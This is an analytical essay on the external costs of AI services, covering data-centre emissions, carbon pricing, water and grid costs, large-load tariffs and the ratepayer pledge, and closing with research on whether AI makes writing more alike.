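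A charge at this level would therefore do little to reduce the number of queries. Nearly all of its effect would come from changes made by data centre operators, and only if the charge depended on emissions rather than the number of queries.

The tiny damage per query and the national total of $24.6 billion are both right. Doing that much damage would take about 800 trillion typical queries. In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said ChatGPT handled 2.5 billion queries a day. At 0.31 Wh each, a year of those queries uses 0.28 TWh and does about $28 million of damage at American rates. The rest of the total comes from heavier uses of AI, training models, and above all computing that isn't AI.

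### Average and marginal emissions

Muller's regional rates are averages, whereas a corrective tax should equal the damage from one more unit of electricity. Suppose a region gets 60% of its electricity from nuclear and wind power and 40% from gas plants that emit 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh. The average rate is 0.16 tonnes. But the nuclear plants and wind farms already produce all they can, so when a new data centre opens, the gas plants supply the extra power. The marginal rate is 0.4 tonnes, two and a half times the average.

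Muller assumes that data centres are part of the steady demand met mostly by plants that run around the clock. This is a reasonable way to divide up last year's pollution, but a new data centre still adds to demand, even if its load is steady. Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber (2026), in *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion*, therefore use marginal rates, which measure the emissions from meeting extra demand. These range from 0.41 to 0.67 tonnes per MWh across 13 American regions. (They cite Muller as another user of marginal rates, but his formula divides by all generation, which gives an average rate.) At $190 a tonne, their rates imply carbon damage of roughly 8 to 13 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with Muller's average of 8 cents. Their local pollution damage is 0.4 to 1.7 cents, below his average of 1.8 cents. Using marginal rates would therefore probably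 raise the charge, but not drastically.

These rates describe the 2023 grid, but a data centre that runs for 20 years also affects which power plants companies build or keep open. The long-run marginal emissions rate could be far lower than today's if the data centre's demand leads to a new solar farm, or far higher if it keeps an old coal plant open.

Steering data centres to clean grids could reduce emissions, since rates differ so much between regions. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues split the projected growth in emissions between higher electricity use and changes in location. For example, if consumption rises from 100 to 200 MWh while average emissions rise from 0.50 to 0.51 tonnes per MWh, total emissions grow by 52 tonnes. The increase in consumption, at the average rate of 0.505 tonnes per MWh, accounts for 50.5 tonnes, or 97%. The shift to places with dirtier electricity accounts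 for the other 1.5 tonnes.

The result for 2024 to 2030 is the same, with 97% of the growth in carbon emissions coming from scale and 3% from location. The split for local pollution is almost identical. These estimates rely on companies' announcements, which imply that data centres in the US would consume 2,086 TWh in 2030, more than twice what the IEA expects for data centres worldwide. Many of the announced data centres will never open, but the split holds as long as the ones that do open have a similar mix of locations.

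Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues conclude that policies to steer where data centres are built would do little, which goes somewhat further than their evidence. They show that companies' choices of location do not drive the growth, but companies made those choices without a strong incentive to avoid dirty grids. Moving a data centre from the region with the highest marginal rate to the one with the lowest would cut its carbon emissions by almost 40% and its local pollution damage by more than three quarters. A charge that varied by region would reward such moves, although no realistic amount of moving could offset a many-fold increase in electricity use.

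### Chips, training and gas turbines

A charge on a data centre's electricity does not cover the pollution from making its chips. Manufacturing and construction account for about a tenth of the lifetime emissions of Google's AI servers if they run on ordinary grid power, according to figures from an earlier Google study cited in *The ultimate carbon cost of a ChatGPT query* (Kron, 2026). In the Claude Code estimate by Vartziotis and colleagues, manufacturing adds less than 2%. Manufacturing's share grows as the electricity gets cleaner.

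Training emissions are also small per query for a popular model. Kron estimates 10,000 tonnes of emissions for training GPT-4 and 1.4 trillion queries over its time as ChatGPT's main model, or 0.007 grams per query. Running an ordinary 0.31 Wh query on the American grid emits about 0.13 grams. Newer models may take far more computing to train, but one more query doesn't cause any of the training that came before it.

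Some data centres generate their own electricity instead of waiting for a grid connection. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas generation to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. In Southaven, Mississippi, gas turbines power SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre. Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, compared satellite readings from April to July 2026 with the same days in the two previous years. Nitrogen dioxide near the turbines had risen by about half, the most abnormal increase among 656 urban locations in the US. The increase extended downwind and grew as the company added turbines.

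Qiang and colleagues estimate that the turbines' nitrogen oxides cause about 4.4 deaths a year, valued at $49 million, with more than 80% of the harm outside Mississippi. Using more recent evidence on how deadly fine particles are would nearly double the estimated deaths. The estimate leaves out soot, ozone and childhood asthma. The $49 million comes to only about 1 cent per kilowatt-hour of the electricity that the turbines seem to generate.

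Turbines without catalytic filters emit 0.46 kilograms of nitrogen oxides per MWh, more than twice the marginal rate of the regional grid, while those with filters emit 0.04. On new turbines, the filters prevent harm worth about one and a half times their cost over 30 years. They cost more than the harm they prevent if the turbines stay only a year or two, or if only the harm inside Mississippi counts. Mississippi classes the turbines as mobile equipment, which exempts them from a power plant's permit and its emission limits. A charge per query would be the same with or without filters, so it would give the company no reason to install them. A charge on nitrogen oxides would give it a reason, as would an emission standard that followed each turbine from site to site. A charge on AI services therefore fails the fifth condition for this harm.

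### The value of a tonne of carbon

Because carbon makes up four fifths of the estimated damage, the size of the charge depends mostly on the dollar value placed on the harm from each ton of carbon, which is contested. Much of the dispute is about discounting, which means giving less weight to harm that is further in the future. At a discount rate of 2% a year, $100 of damage in 200 years counts as about $1.90 today. At 3% it counts as 27 cents, and at 7% as almost nothing. Supporters of discounting argue that future people will probably be richer and that money invested now would grow. Critics reply that a death 200 years from now is as bad as a death today.

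Another dispute is over whose losses count. ArentFox Schiff's *New White House Guidance Moves 'Social Cost of Carbon' Metric* explains that long-standing US guidance told agencies to use discount rates of 3% and 7% and to consider domestic effects. The Obama administration departed from that guidance and counted damage worldwide. Donald Trump cut the social cost of carbon in his first term and Joe Biden raised it again, according to Argus Media.

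The US no longer has an official figure for the damage caused by a tonne of carbon emissions. The White House's *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154 Entitled Unleashing American Energy* (2025) ended the policy of maintaining a uniform estimate, and the budget office said the uncertainties "are too great". Uncertainty is a poor reason to use zero, because zero is also an estimate and is almost certainly too low. Germany's Federal Environment Agency recommended €300 a tonne for emissions in 2024, or €880 for analysts who give future generations' welfare the same weight as that of people today.

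In a paper from August 2026, Kron puts the cost of a query at 1.2 cents for 1,000 tokens and $1.20 for 100,000 tokens, hundreds of times more than Muller's figures imply for an ordinary query. Most of the difference comes from the price of carbon. Kron uses about $27,000 per tonne of carbon dioxide, a value from a 2020 study by Archer and colleagues, who expressed future damage as a share of today's world output and added it up over a million years. At $190 a tonne, Kron's 1,000-token query would cost 0.008 cents, within a factor of three of the figure in the table above.

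Archer and colleagues give a range of about $2,700 to $200,000 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and a total over a million years depends heavily on what later generations do. If they learn to remove carbon dioxide from the air for less than $27,000 a tonne, they can limit the damage to the cost of removing it. Anyone who accepts the $27,000 figure should also apply it to everything else that burns fuel. Average American grid power would then carry a charge of about $11 per kilowatt-hour, more than 80 times its commercial price. That would be an argument for ending fossil fuel use almost at once, and AI would be a minor part of it.

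### What polluters already pay

Muller's damage figures don't subtract what power companies already spend on emission permits, which in some places is a lot. The European Union caps emissions from power plants and heavy industry, and power companies generally have to buy a permit for each tonne they emit. California and a group of north-eastern states have similar schemes. Texas, Ohio and Iowa, which are among the states where data centres do the most damage, put no price on carbon, and neither does the federal government. Gross (2026), in *Trump Doubles Down on Climate Denial*, reported that in September 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency also revoked its limits on greenhouse gases from power plants.

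A carbon tax of $50 a tonne would leave $140 of Muller's $190 for a charge on AI to cover. Under a binding cap on emissions, the charge would have nothing left to cover, even if permits cost only $50 a tonne. When a new data centre in Germany makes a gas plant run longer, the plant needs more permits. This raises the permit price, and a steelworks or another power plant elsewhere in Europe cuts its emissions by the same amount. The data centre pays its share through a higher electricity price.

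In Europe, where power plants already need carbon permits from a capped supply, a carbon charge on AI would charge for the same emissions twice. Suppose permits cost $80 a tonne and the marginal plant emits 0.4 tonnes per MWh. The price of power then already includes $32 per MWh for carbon. A further charge of $76 per MWh, based on damage of $190 a tonne, might persuade a data centre to use less electricity, but this would free up permits for someone else to use, so Europe would have fewer AI services and the same emissions.

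Real caps are somewhat looser than this. The European scheme cancels some permits when too many are in circulation, so a fall in demand can reduce total emissions a little. The north-eastern American states release extra permits when the price gets high, and they can import power from neighbours that have no cap. Governments may also loosen a cap if data centres push up the price of permits, in which case the new demand increases emissions. A carbon cap also doesn't limit local air pollution. If a plant upwind of a city meets the extra demand, people in the city breathe more particles, even if carbon emissions fall elsewhere.

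Many AI companies also buy clean power voluntarily. Technology companies signed about 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Google's estimate of 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide per median prompt includes credit for such purchases. At the US average rate, the 0.24 Wh used by that prompt would emit 0.09 grams. A company should pay a lower charge if its contract pays for a wind farm that nobody would otherwise have built, because it has dealt with part of the harm. Buying the output of an existing dam leaves other customers with a dirtier mix of electricity.

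The right charge therefore depends as much on where the electricity comes from as on how much a query uses. By Muller's figures, a data centre in Texas causes about 7.6 cents of carbon damage and 1.3 cents of local damage per kilowatt-hour, and its operator pays for neither through a carbon price. Under a firm cap on carbon, the same data centre would owe only the 1.3 cents. A uniform charge of 9.8 cents would be roughly right for Texas but more than seven times the right amount under the cap.

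## Water use, grid costs and other customers' bills

A data centre can also raise its neighbours' water and electricity bills. Most households buy water and power delivery from a local monopoly, at rates set by a regulator or local government. Those rates determine how much of the cost of serving a new data centre other customers pay.

### How utilities set rates

A utility first adds up what it expects to spend in a year, including fuel, staff and the cost of paying off its pipes, wires and plants. The regulator divides this total among classes of customer, such as homes, shops and factories, and then divides each class's share by the amount that class will probably buy to get an average rate. Regulators try to split the total according to cost causation, the principle that whoever causes a cost should pay it. If factories account for 30% of demand in the busiest hour, they might pay 30%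 of the cost of lines that have to be big enough for that hour.

Averaging costs across customers can undermine the principle. Suppose a utility spends $50 million a year on its wires and sells a billion kilowatt-hours, so it charges 5 cents per kilowatt-hour for the wires. A data centre then buys another 250 million kilowatt-hours a year. If the existing wires can handle the load, the charge falls to 4 cents and everyone gains. If the data centre needs new lines that cost $20 million a year, the charge rises to 5.6 cents. The data centre pays $14 million, and the other customers pay $6 million more than before for lines they didn't need.

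Uncertainty makes this worse, because utilities have to build before they know how much power a data centre will use. Faivre and Cen point out that if the centre uses less than forecast, the utility can ask the regulator to let it recover the shortfall from other classes of customer, which can raise household bills.

### What a gallon of water costs other people

Withdrawal is the water a user takes from a river, aquifer or public supply. Consumption is the part that doesn't come back, mostly because it evaporates. Many data centres return little water because they cool their machines by evaporating it, while homes return most of theirs through the sewer. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates that American data centres consume about 75% of the water they withdraw, compared with 12% for other users of public systems.

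If data centres keep using as much water per unit of computing as in 2024, they will withdraw 80 to 150 billion gallons (about 300 to 570 billion litres) in 2030. That is around 1% of all withdrawals from US public water systems, but 4% to 7% of consumption. The large technology companies whose reports Han and colleagues examined consumed an average of 0.55 litres on site per kilowatt-hour of computing, with individual operators ranging from 0.06 to 1.36 litres. At that average, a typical 0.31 Wh query evaporates only about 0.15 millilitres, or three drops.

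These figures cover only water used at the data centre. The power plants that supply its electricity usually use more, but most of that water isn't drinkable and doesn't come from a public system. If a power plant takes water that others need, a charge on the plant would address this more directly than a charge on AI, and the same is true of the plant's exhaust.

The external cost of evaporating a gallon depends on who would have used it. Suppose a water utility's rates cover pumping and treatment but not the water itself, and a data centre can avoid evaporating 1,000 gallons by moving some computing to another site, at a net cost of $6. In a wet basin, the river carries more water than anyone wants, while in a dry basin, farmers downstream use all of it and need it most in August.

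| | Wet basin | Dry basin, January | Dry basin, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth of 1,000 gallons to the next user | $0 | $1.50 | $10 |
| Net benefit of moving the computing | −$6 | −$4.50 | $4 |

With a scarcity charge equal to the first row, the data centre would move work only in August in the dry basin, the only case where moving is worthwhile. A uniform charge of $4 would never make it move work, and one of $7 would make it do so in all three cases, wasting money in two of them. No scarcity charge is needed if the utility had to buy the farmers' water rights at a fair price, because the data centre's water bill then already includes what the farmers gave up.

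Even at $10 per thousand gallons, the water for a typical query would cost 0.00004 cents, compared with 0.003 cents for the pollution from its electricity. If all the water that American data centres consume in 2030 were scarce enough to justify that price, the total cost would be $0.6 billion to $1.1 billion, but most of it will be much less scarce.

A water charge can also increase pollution by encouraging data centres to use dry cooling, which blows air over the equipment instead of evaporating water but takes more electricity. One company's mainly dry-cooled site in Nevada used 6% to 10% more electricity per unit of computing than its site that relied on evaporation. Evaporating 1,000 gallons of water carries away the heat from roughly 2,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity, so saving that water might take another 150 to 250 kilowatt-hours. At Muller's average of 9.8 cents of pollution damage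 per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity would do $15 to $25 of harm, which is more than the water is worth in the example, even in August. A government that charged for water but not for pollution could therefore make matters worse.

### Peak demand on water systems

A town has to build its treatment plant, pumps and pipes for the hottest day of the year, so a user's peak demand can matter more than its annual total. Engineers call the ratio of a user's highest daily use to its average daily use the peaking factor. Han and colleagues estimate factors of 3 to 10 for data centres, compared with 1.5 to 2.5 for other customers combined. The factor is often highest for data centres that use little water over the year, because they evaporate water only when the weather is too hot for air cooling.

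The most extreme case they found is an AI data centre in Wisconsin. It requested 0.7 million gallons a day of capacity, about 30 times the roughly 23,000 it would use on average. At a hypothetical rate of $5 per thousand gallons, it would pay the town about $42,000 a year for water. Building the capacity could cost $7 million to $28 million, at the $10 to $40 per gallon of daily capacity that the national estimates imply. Paying that off at 5% a year would take $350,000 to $1.4 million annually. If the town charged only by volume, other customers would have to make up nearly all of the difference.

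Many towns have little water capacity to spare. In the most recent federal survey, from 2006, systems serving 10,000 to 50,000 people had an average surplus of 0.84 million gallons a day. A 100-megawatt data centre with evaporative cooling generally needs 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons a day at its peak, and more in a hot climate. Han and colleagues project that data centres nationally will need 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new capacity by 2030 if their water intensity stays at its 2024 level, compared with New York City's average supply of about 1,000 million. They value this new capacity at $7 billion to $58 billion. If data centres cut their water use per unit of computing by 10% each year, the projected need falls to 227 to 604 million gallons a day.

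Unless it finds outside funding, Newton County, Georgia, expects to raise water rates by 33% over two years to pay for upgrades that will serve industrial users and future growth. Rates there normally rise about 2% a year. Elsewhere, one technology company paid $25 million for water and sewer improvements in Leesburg, Virginia, in return for 640,000 gallons a day, and another has pledged up to $400 million for water systems near its data centres in Louisiana. State laws often require large users to pay a proportionate share of these costs. Where such laws apply, most of the cost of new pipes does not meet the third condition, because the company that causes it already pays.

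Money does not always solve the problem, because a new source of water can take 20 years or more to develop. According to county records, expanding one Virginia project's supply from 2 to 8 million gallons a day "will limit the water supply available" to other places in the region. If a factory cannot open there as a result, outsiders bear a cost unless the price the data centre pays for water reflects that loss.

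Several technology companies promise to become "water positive", which means restoring more water than they consume. Restoration projects can help a river over a year, but they don't add capacity to a town's treatment plant. A fee for each gallon of daily capacity that a data centre reserves would match the cost of that capacity more closely than a fee on annual volume. Some utilities prefer to limit how much water data centres use. West Des Moines Water Works in Iowa said in 2022 that it would consider new data centres only if they could greatly reduce their peak use.

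### Data centres and electricity prices

*Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026) finds that data centres have already raised American wholesale power prices, which utilities and other suppliers pay to generators, by 2% to 6% on average. This is the most detailed national estimate of the effect, and it comes from two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas and one at the University of California, Davis.

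They model 3,368 generating units that burn coal, gas or oil. For each unit, they estimate the cost of producing one more megawatt-hour from its fuel use, fuel prices, maintenance and pollution permits. For every hour from 2021 to September 2025, the model meets each region's demand by running the cheapest available units first. The most expensive unit needed sets the price. They then subtract the data centres' electricity use and run the model again. If a region needs a $45 unit with data centres and only a $40 unit without them, data centres add $5 to that hour's price.

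The effect varies widely by region. Kay and colleagues estimate that data centres added about $5 per megawatt-hour, or more than 10%, in Virginia and the Carolinas in 2024 and 2025, and about $4 in much of the north-west. In Texas, which has the second-largest concentration of data centres, they added less than $1, probably because the state has built so much new supply. They added less than 75 cents in most of California, so they explain little of its high electricity rates. If a utility passed on the full $5, a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year would pay $50 more a year.

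The researchers don't know how much electricity each data centre uses, so they test several assumptions, and these account for much of the range in their results. They also assume that any extra power comes from within the region. When they let neighbouring regions trade freely, the effect in Virginia falls substantially, while prices in some other regions rise.

Researchers project that data centres could raise wholesale electricity prices by about 20% by 2028 with moderate construction, or 50% if companies build everything they have announced and run it at full power. They consider the second case highly unlikely. Both projections assume that new power plants will be built as planned, with or without the data centres. If a quarter of the new plants are being built only because of data centres, the main estimates overstate the price effect in late 2028 by around 10%. If companies build fewer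 wind and solar farms than planned, the effect will be larger.

### Higher prices and average-cost pricing

Whether a price rise of this kind is an external cost depends partly on how the region sells its power. Suppose old plants can generate 100 million kilowatt-hours a month at a cost of 4 cents each, and existing customers use all of it. A new data centre needs another 25 million, which only a gas plant can supply, at a cost of 8 cents each.

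| | Competitive market | Regulated average cost |
|---|---|---|
| New price per kWh | 8 cents | 4.8 cents |
| Extra paid by existing customers | $4 million | $0.8 million |
| Paid by the data centre | $2 million | $1.2 million |
| Cost of the data centre's power | $2 million | $2 million |

In the competitive market, the data centre pays the full cost of its power. Existing customers pay $4 million more, but this is a transfer (a pecuniary effect) because it goes to the owners of the old plants as profit. Under average-cost regulation, existing customers pay only $0.8 million more, but that increase includes an external cost, since it covers part of the cost of the data centre's power. The data centre pays 4.8 cents for electricity that costs 8 cents to produce, so it has reason to use too much.

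Kay and colleagues estimate that data centres raised total payments to fossil-fuel generators by $34.4 billion from 2021 to September 2025. Of this, $21.8 billion covered fuel and other running costs, and $12.6 billion was extra profit. About $5.6 billion of the profit came from regions with competitive markets. The remaining $7.0 billion came from regions where utilities own the power plants and regulators set prices by cost, so it should eventually return to customers. The $12.6 billion doesn't measure what households lost, because data centres paid some of it themselves and nuclear plants and wind farms also earned more.

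There is a reasonable case for counting even the competitive price rise as an external cost. High prices normally attract new supply, but a new power plant can wait more than five years for a grid connection. Few households can buy insurance against several years of high prices, which is the kind of missing market Greenwald and Stiglitz had in mind. But a price rise caused by a new car factory or a cold winter hurts households in the same way, so the argument supports help with energy bills or faster grid connections more than a charge on AI.

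### Grid investment charged to others

The case for calling shifted grid costs external is stronger, because new lines use up real resources. But data centre companies can reply that they bring in revenue as well as costs. In the example of the utility's wires, everyone's rate fell when the data centre used spare capacity. Kay and colleagues work out when this gain outweighs the rise in the price of power. Let *s* be the share of customers' bills that pays for fixed costs such as wires, *d* the proportional increase in electricity use due to data centres, and *η* the percentage increase in supply that follows a 1% rise in the wholesale price. The part of the bill that pays for power rises by the proportion *d*/*η*, while the fixed part is spread over more sales and shrinks to 1/(1 + *d*) of its former size. Even if data centres add nothing to fixed costs, other customers' bills fall only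 if

s ≥ (1 + d) / (1 + d + η).

For example, if data centres increase electricity use by 10% and *η* is 1, the threshold is 52%. At that share, a customer who used to pay 4.8 cents for power and 5.2 cents for wires now pays 5.2 cents for power and 4.8 cents for wires, so the total stays the same. The threshold is 56% in the median American region and above 80% in many regions. The calculation assumes all customers share fixed costs equally, but industrial customers often pay lower rates than households, which makes a fall in household bills less likely.

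Kay and colleagues conclude that even if data centres pay for every grid upgrade, they may have to make further payments to other customers to keep those customers' bills from rising. A payment that offsets higher market prices might be fair, but it would compensate customers for a transfer rather than correct an external cost.

It can also be hard to say who caused a grid investment. A utility may replace an old substation earlier than planned because a data centre is coming, and a growing suburb may then use half of the new one. Charging the data centre the full cost would be as inaccurate as spreading it across everyone's bills.

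### The risk of blackouts

In the most extreme projection to 2028, some regions don't have enough power plants to meet demand for a significant number of hours. Reliability is partly a public good, because in a shortage the grid operator usually cuts off whole districts and cannot spare only the customers who would pay most to keep their power. A data centre that runs during a shortage therefore increases everyone's risk of losing power.

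Suppose there is a 5% chance of a shortage in a given hour, and people value the power they would lose at $10 per kilowatt-hour. If the data centre keeps running during a shortage, each megawatt-hour it uses is one that other people lose. The expected external cost is 5% of $10,000, or $500 per megawatt-hour, which is many times a normal wholesale price. This cost is zero in an hour with no risk of shortage. For this reason, some electricity markets raise prices sharply when supplies are tight, and a data centre that pays those prices already bears much of the cost.

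The best argument against counting this risk is that a data centre can agree to let the grid operator disconnect it before anyone else, which removes the external cost in the example. Many data centres could keep working on backup generators, but these often burn diesel. Emission factors collected in *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026) imply that a diesel generator without pollution controls emits about 45 times as much nitrogen oxide per unit of electricity as a gas plant.

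Moving work between data centres could ease both shortages and high prices. Kay and colleagues calculate where computing would take place if the only aim were to minimise the cost of generating its electricity. Texas would host 49% of it instead of 12%, and the region around Virginia less than 1% instead of 39%. This would have saved $50 million to $100 million in most months. The calculation ignores construction costs, delays in sending data and limits on power lines, so companies could achieve only part of the saving.

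### Large-load tariffs

Utilities have mostly responded to the risk of cost shifting with large-load tariffs, which are special terms for customers that need a lot of power. In July 2025, Ohio's utilities commission approved one of the best-known of these tariffs for the utility AEP Ohio. The commission argued that the tariff would protect other customers from paying for underused lines, according to the American Public Power Association.

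The tariff applies to new data centres and expansions of more than 25 megawatts. Utility Dive, a trade publication, reports that the minimum monthly bill depends on the customer's contracted capacity or its highest demand in the previous 11 months. A large data centre must pay for at least 85% of its contracted capacity even if it uses less. The previous tariff's minimum was 65%, according to the law firm Vorys.

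Suppose a data centre contracts for 100 megawatts at $10,000 per megawatt a month but uses only 40. If it paid only for what it used, it would owe $400,000 and leave other customers to cover $600,000. It would owe $650,000 under the old minimum and $850,000 under the new one.

The terms last up to 12 years, including up to four in which the data centre builds up its load. During this build-up, its payments depend on a rising share of the contracted load, which Data Center Frontier's *Ohio Sets New Precedent* gives as 50%, 65%, 80% and 90%. Data centres must also show that they are financially sound, and many must put up collateral. A customer that leaves early, after an initial period, owes three years of minimum charges, or $30.6 million in the example. These terms discourage developers from reserving power for projects they may never build.

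Ohio's official consumer advocate supported the tariff. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, opposed it, and Scioto Post, a local news site, reports that Microsoft, Google and Amazon's data centre business had contributed to a rival settlement. One objection is that the tariff singles out one industry, although a steelworks that needs 100 megawatts requires similar lines and can leave them just as idle. The Center for Data Innovation's *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users* (2026) raises this objection to federal legislation and argues that the rules should cover every user of 100 megawatts or more. The tariff's defenders can answer that data centres are arriving faster and in larger sizes than other customers, but that supports a size threshold, which would cover large data centres anyway.

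Others may object that the tariff is too weak. If a $100 million power line is paid off evenly over 40 years and the data centre closes after 12, other customers could be left with $70 million of the cost unless someone else needs the line. The tariff also exempts existing data centres from most of its terms. According to the Kentucky Public Service Commission, Kentucky Power, a utility in a neighbouring state, proposed stricter terms in 2024, with 20-year contracts and a 90% minimum.

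A high minimum bill also weakens the incentive to use less power. A data centre that must pay for 85 megawatts gains nothing on this part of its bill by cutting its demand from 85 to 60, even on a hot afternoon when the grid is short of power. For the same reason, the tariff adds almost nothing to the cost of one more AI query. It affects how much capacity companies reserve, which is a better target for grid costs than the query because those reservations lead utilities to build lines.

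The tariff deals with the cost of delivering power rather than generating it. A later Ohio order partly addresses generation costs. AEP Ohio buys power at auction for customers who haven't chosen a supplier, and a large data centre among them could raise the price for the rest. According to the Athens Independent, the order keeps the costs of serving a data centre from affecting the other customers.

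### Pledges to pay the full cost

On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They promised to "build, bring, or buy" enough new power for their data centres and to pay for the necessary grid upgrades. They also promised to negotiate separate rates with utilities and to pay those rates whether or not they use the power. The pledge also covers local jobs and making backup generators available in emergencies, but it doesn't mention water.

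If companies kept these promises in full, they would remove most of the external costs of connecting data centres to the grid. New power plants would also hold down the wholesale price, but only if they started up as early as the data centres did. In the accompanying proclamation (Federal Register, 2026), Donald Trump goes further, saying the companies "guarantee" that their energy needs will not increase household electricity costs. No company can be sure of that, because the wholesale price also depends on its competitors' data centres and on how quickly others build power plants.

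The proclamation calls the pledge national policy but sets no penalties or deadlines and assigns no agency to check compliance. The law firm Perkins Coie's *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection* describes the pledge as industry self-commitment, not a new legal mandate. A company becomes legally bound when it signs a contract with a utility or when a state regulator imposes a tariff like Ohio's. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep the pledge, since angry residents can persuade local officials to reject a data centre.

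By September 2026, more than 300 companies, utilities and others had signed the pledge, according to Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026). That month the House of Representatives voted 417–3 for a bill to put parts of the pledge into law. It would require state regulators to consider making large data centres pay for grid upgrades, but would let them decide against it. Martin Heinrich, a Democratic senator, blocked quick passage and proposed a bill that would make payment compulsory, which a Republican senator blocked.

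On September 30, the Senate voted 57–43 in favor of taking up the House bill, but the motion needed 60 votes. Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026) quotes the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, who called the bill "toothless", and the Republican leader John Thune, who accused Democrats of denying his party a win before an election. The bill might not have changed much. Howland's *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (2026) cites the research firm ClearView Energy Partners, which expected the bill to "largely reinforce" a move to large-load tariffs that states had already begun.

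## Whether AI makes writing and ideas more alike

No instrument directly measures a loss of cultural variety, and researchers disagree about how to detect one. Homogenisation is a fall in the variety of what a group produces, and it can happen while each person's work improves. For example, ten people writing stories about the sea on their own might come up with ten different plots, four of them dull. With a chatbot's help, all ten stories might be good, but six might be about a lighthouse keeper.

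Texts can become alike in style, with similar vocabulary and sentence structure, or in their ideas, as with the lighthouse keepers. More essays on a disputed question can reach the same conclusion. Writers can also drift from their own culture's habits towards those of a dominant one. These changes don't always happen together, since an essay in standard prose can still make an unusual argument.

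### The original finding

Doshi and Hauser (2024) ran an experiment in which some people got ideas from an AI model before writing a short story. The ideas improved individual stories but made them more similar to one another. Padmakumar and He (2024) found that argumentative essays written with InstructGPT, a model trained on human feedback, also resembled each other more and had less varied words and content.

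Most studies of this kind measure similarity with embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a computer model produces to represent texts. Texts with related meanings usually get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if they have nothing in common. Researchers average this score over all pairs of texts to measure how alike a group's writing is.

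Liu and Shu (2026) report in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* that, on Doshi and Hauser's published measure, stories by writers who saw one AI idea were 0.56 standard deviations closer to the rest of their group than stories written without AI were to theirs. This means a typical story from the AI group was more like its group than about 70% of the stories written without AI were like theirs. Liu and Shu recalculated the effect with three other embedding models and still found it each time, at 0.29 to 0.50 standard deviations.

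### How a model could narrow a group's writing

If ten writers ask the same chatbot for a plot, several may get the same suggestion, whereas they would probably get ten different ones if each asked a different friend.

Training adds to this. A language model first learns to predict text from a vast range of writing. In post-training, developers then train it to give answers that people or automated judges rate highly. If 55% of raters prefer a river as a metaphor for time and 45% prefer a thief, a model that imitated the raters would choose the river 55% of the time, but one trained only to win the most approval would choose it every time. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) reports that post-training is the cause of narrowing that earlier studies identify most consistently.

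Models also learn from text that earlier models helped to write. Repeated training on a model's own output can eliminate rare material, but it doesn't necessarily make the people who use the model more alike. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, show why in a mathematical model. If a writer's preferred style is *r*, the AI's style is *q*, and *λ* is the strength of the pressure to conform, from 0 to 1, the writer's style eventually settles at

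p = (1 − λ)r + λq.

Say one writer uses "however" rather than "but" 10% of the time and another 50%, while the AI uses it 20% of the time. If *λ* is 0.5, the writers settle at 15% and 35%, which halves the gap between them from 40 points to 20. If the developer keeps retraining the AI on both writers' output, the AI drifts to their average of 30%, and the writers end up at 20% and 40%, still 20 points apart. Retraining changes the norm they move towards but not how close together they end up, which depends on the pressure to conform. This result is theoretical, and Thejaswi and colleagues illustrate it with simulated rather than real writers.

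### Answers from different companies' models

Switching between chatbots may restore little variety, because different companies' models can give similar answers. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests, collecting 50 answers per model to each request. In their main results, which cover 25 models, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which come from different companies, scored 0.81 and used some of the same phrases to advertise phone cases.

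It is hard to tell whether 0.8 is high without something to compare it with. Jiang and colleagues report that answers to randomly chosen requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, though they call this only a reference for the scale. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that any two sensible answers to the same question would beat it. They looked instead at answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief:

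| Pairs of answers | Share with similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Unrelated requests | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas | 20% or 32%, depending on how ideas are sorted |
| Same request, all answers | 61% |

Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same question, but not all of it. The models' answers score above 0.8 for similarity two to three times as often as answers with different ideas do.

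Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute the best-known example, Jiang and colleagues' report that AI models' metaphors for time formed two visible groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues had an AI model label 2,150 answers from models in the original study, 90% mentioned a river and only 3% mentioned weaving. The original description was wrong, but the corrected figures don't show more varied answers. The river still appeared in 80% of 750 answers from 15 newer models.

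However, time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, and people may be just as likely to choose the river, which has been a metaphor for time since Heraclitus. Neither team had human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some through crowdsourcing but suspected that AI had written most of the responses.

### Experiments on people's writing

Similar answers from chatbots matter less if people rewrite or ignore them. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short pieces in English, about a favourite food, a public figure, a festival and a request for leave. Some participants, chosen at random, saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The average similarity between Indian and American essays was 0.48 without suggestions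 and 0.54 with them, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations.

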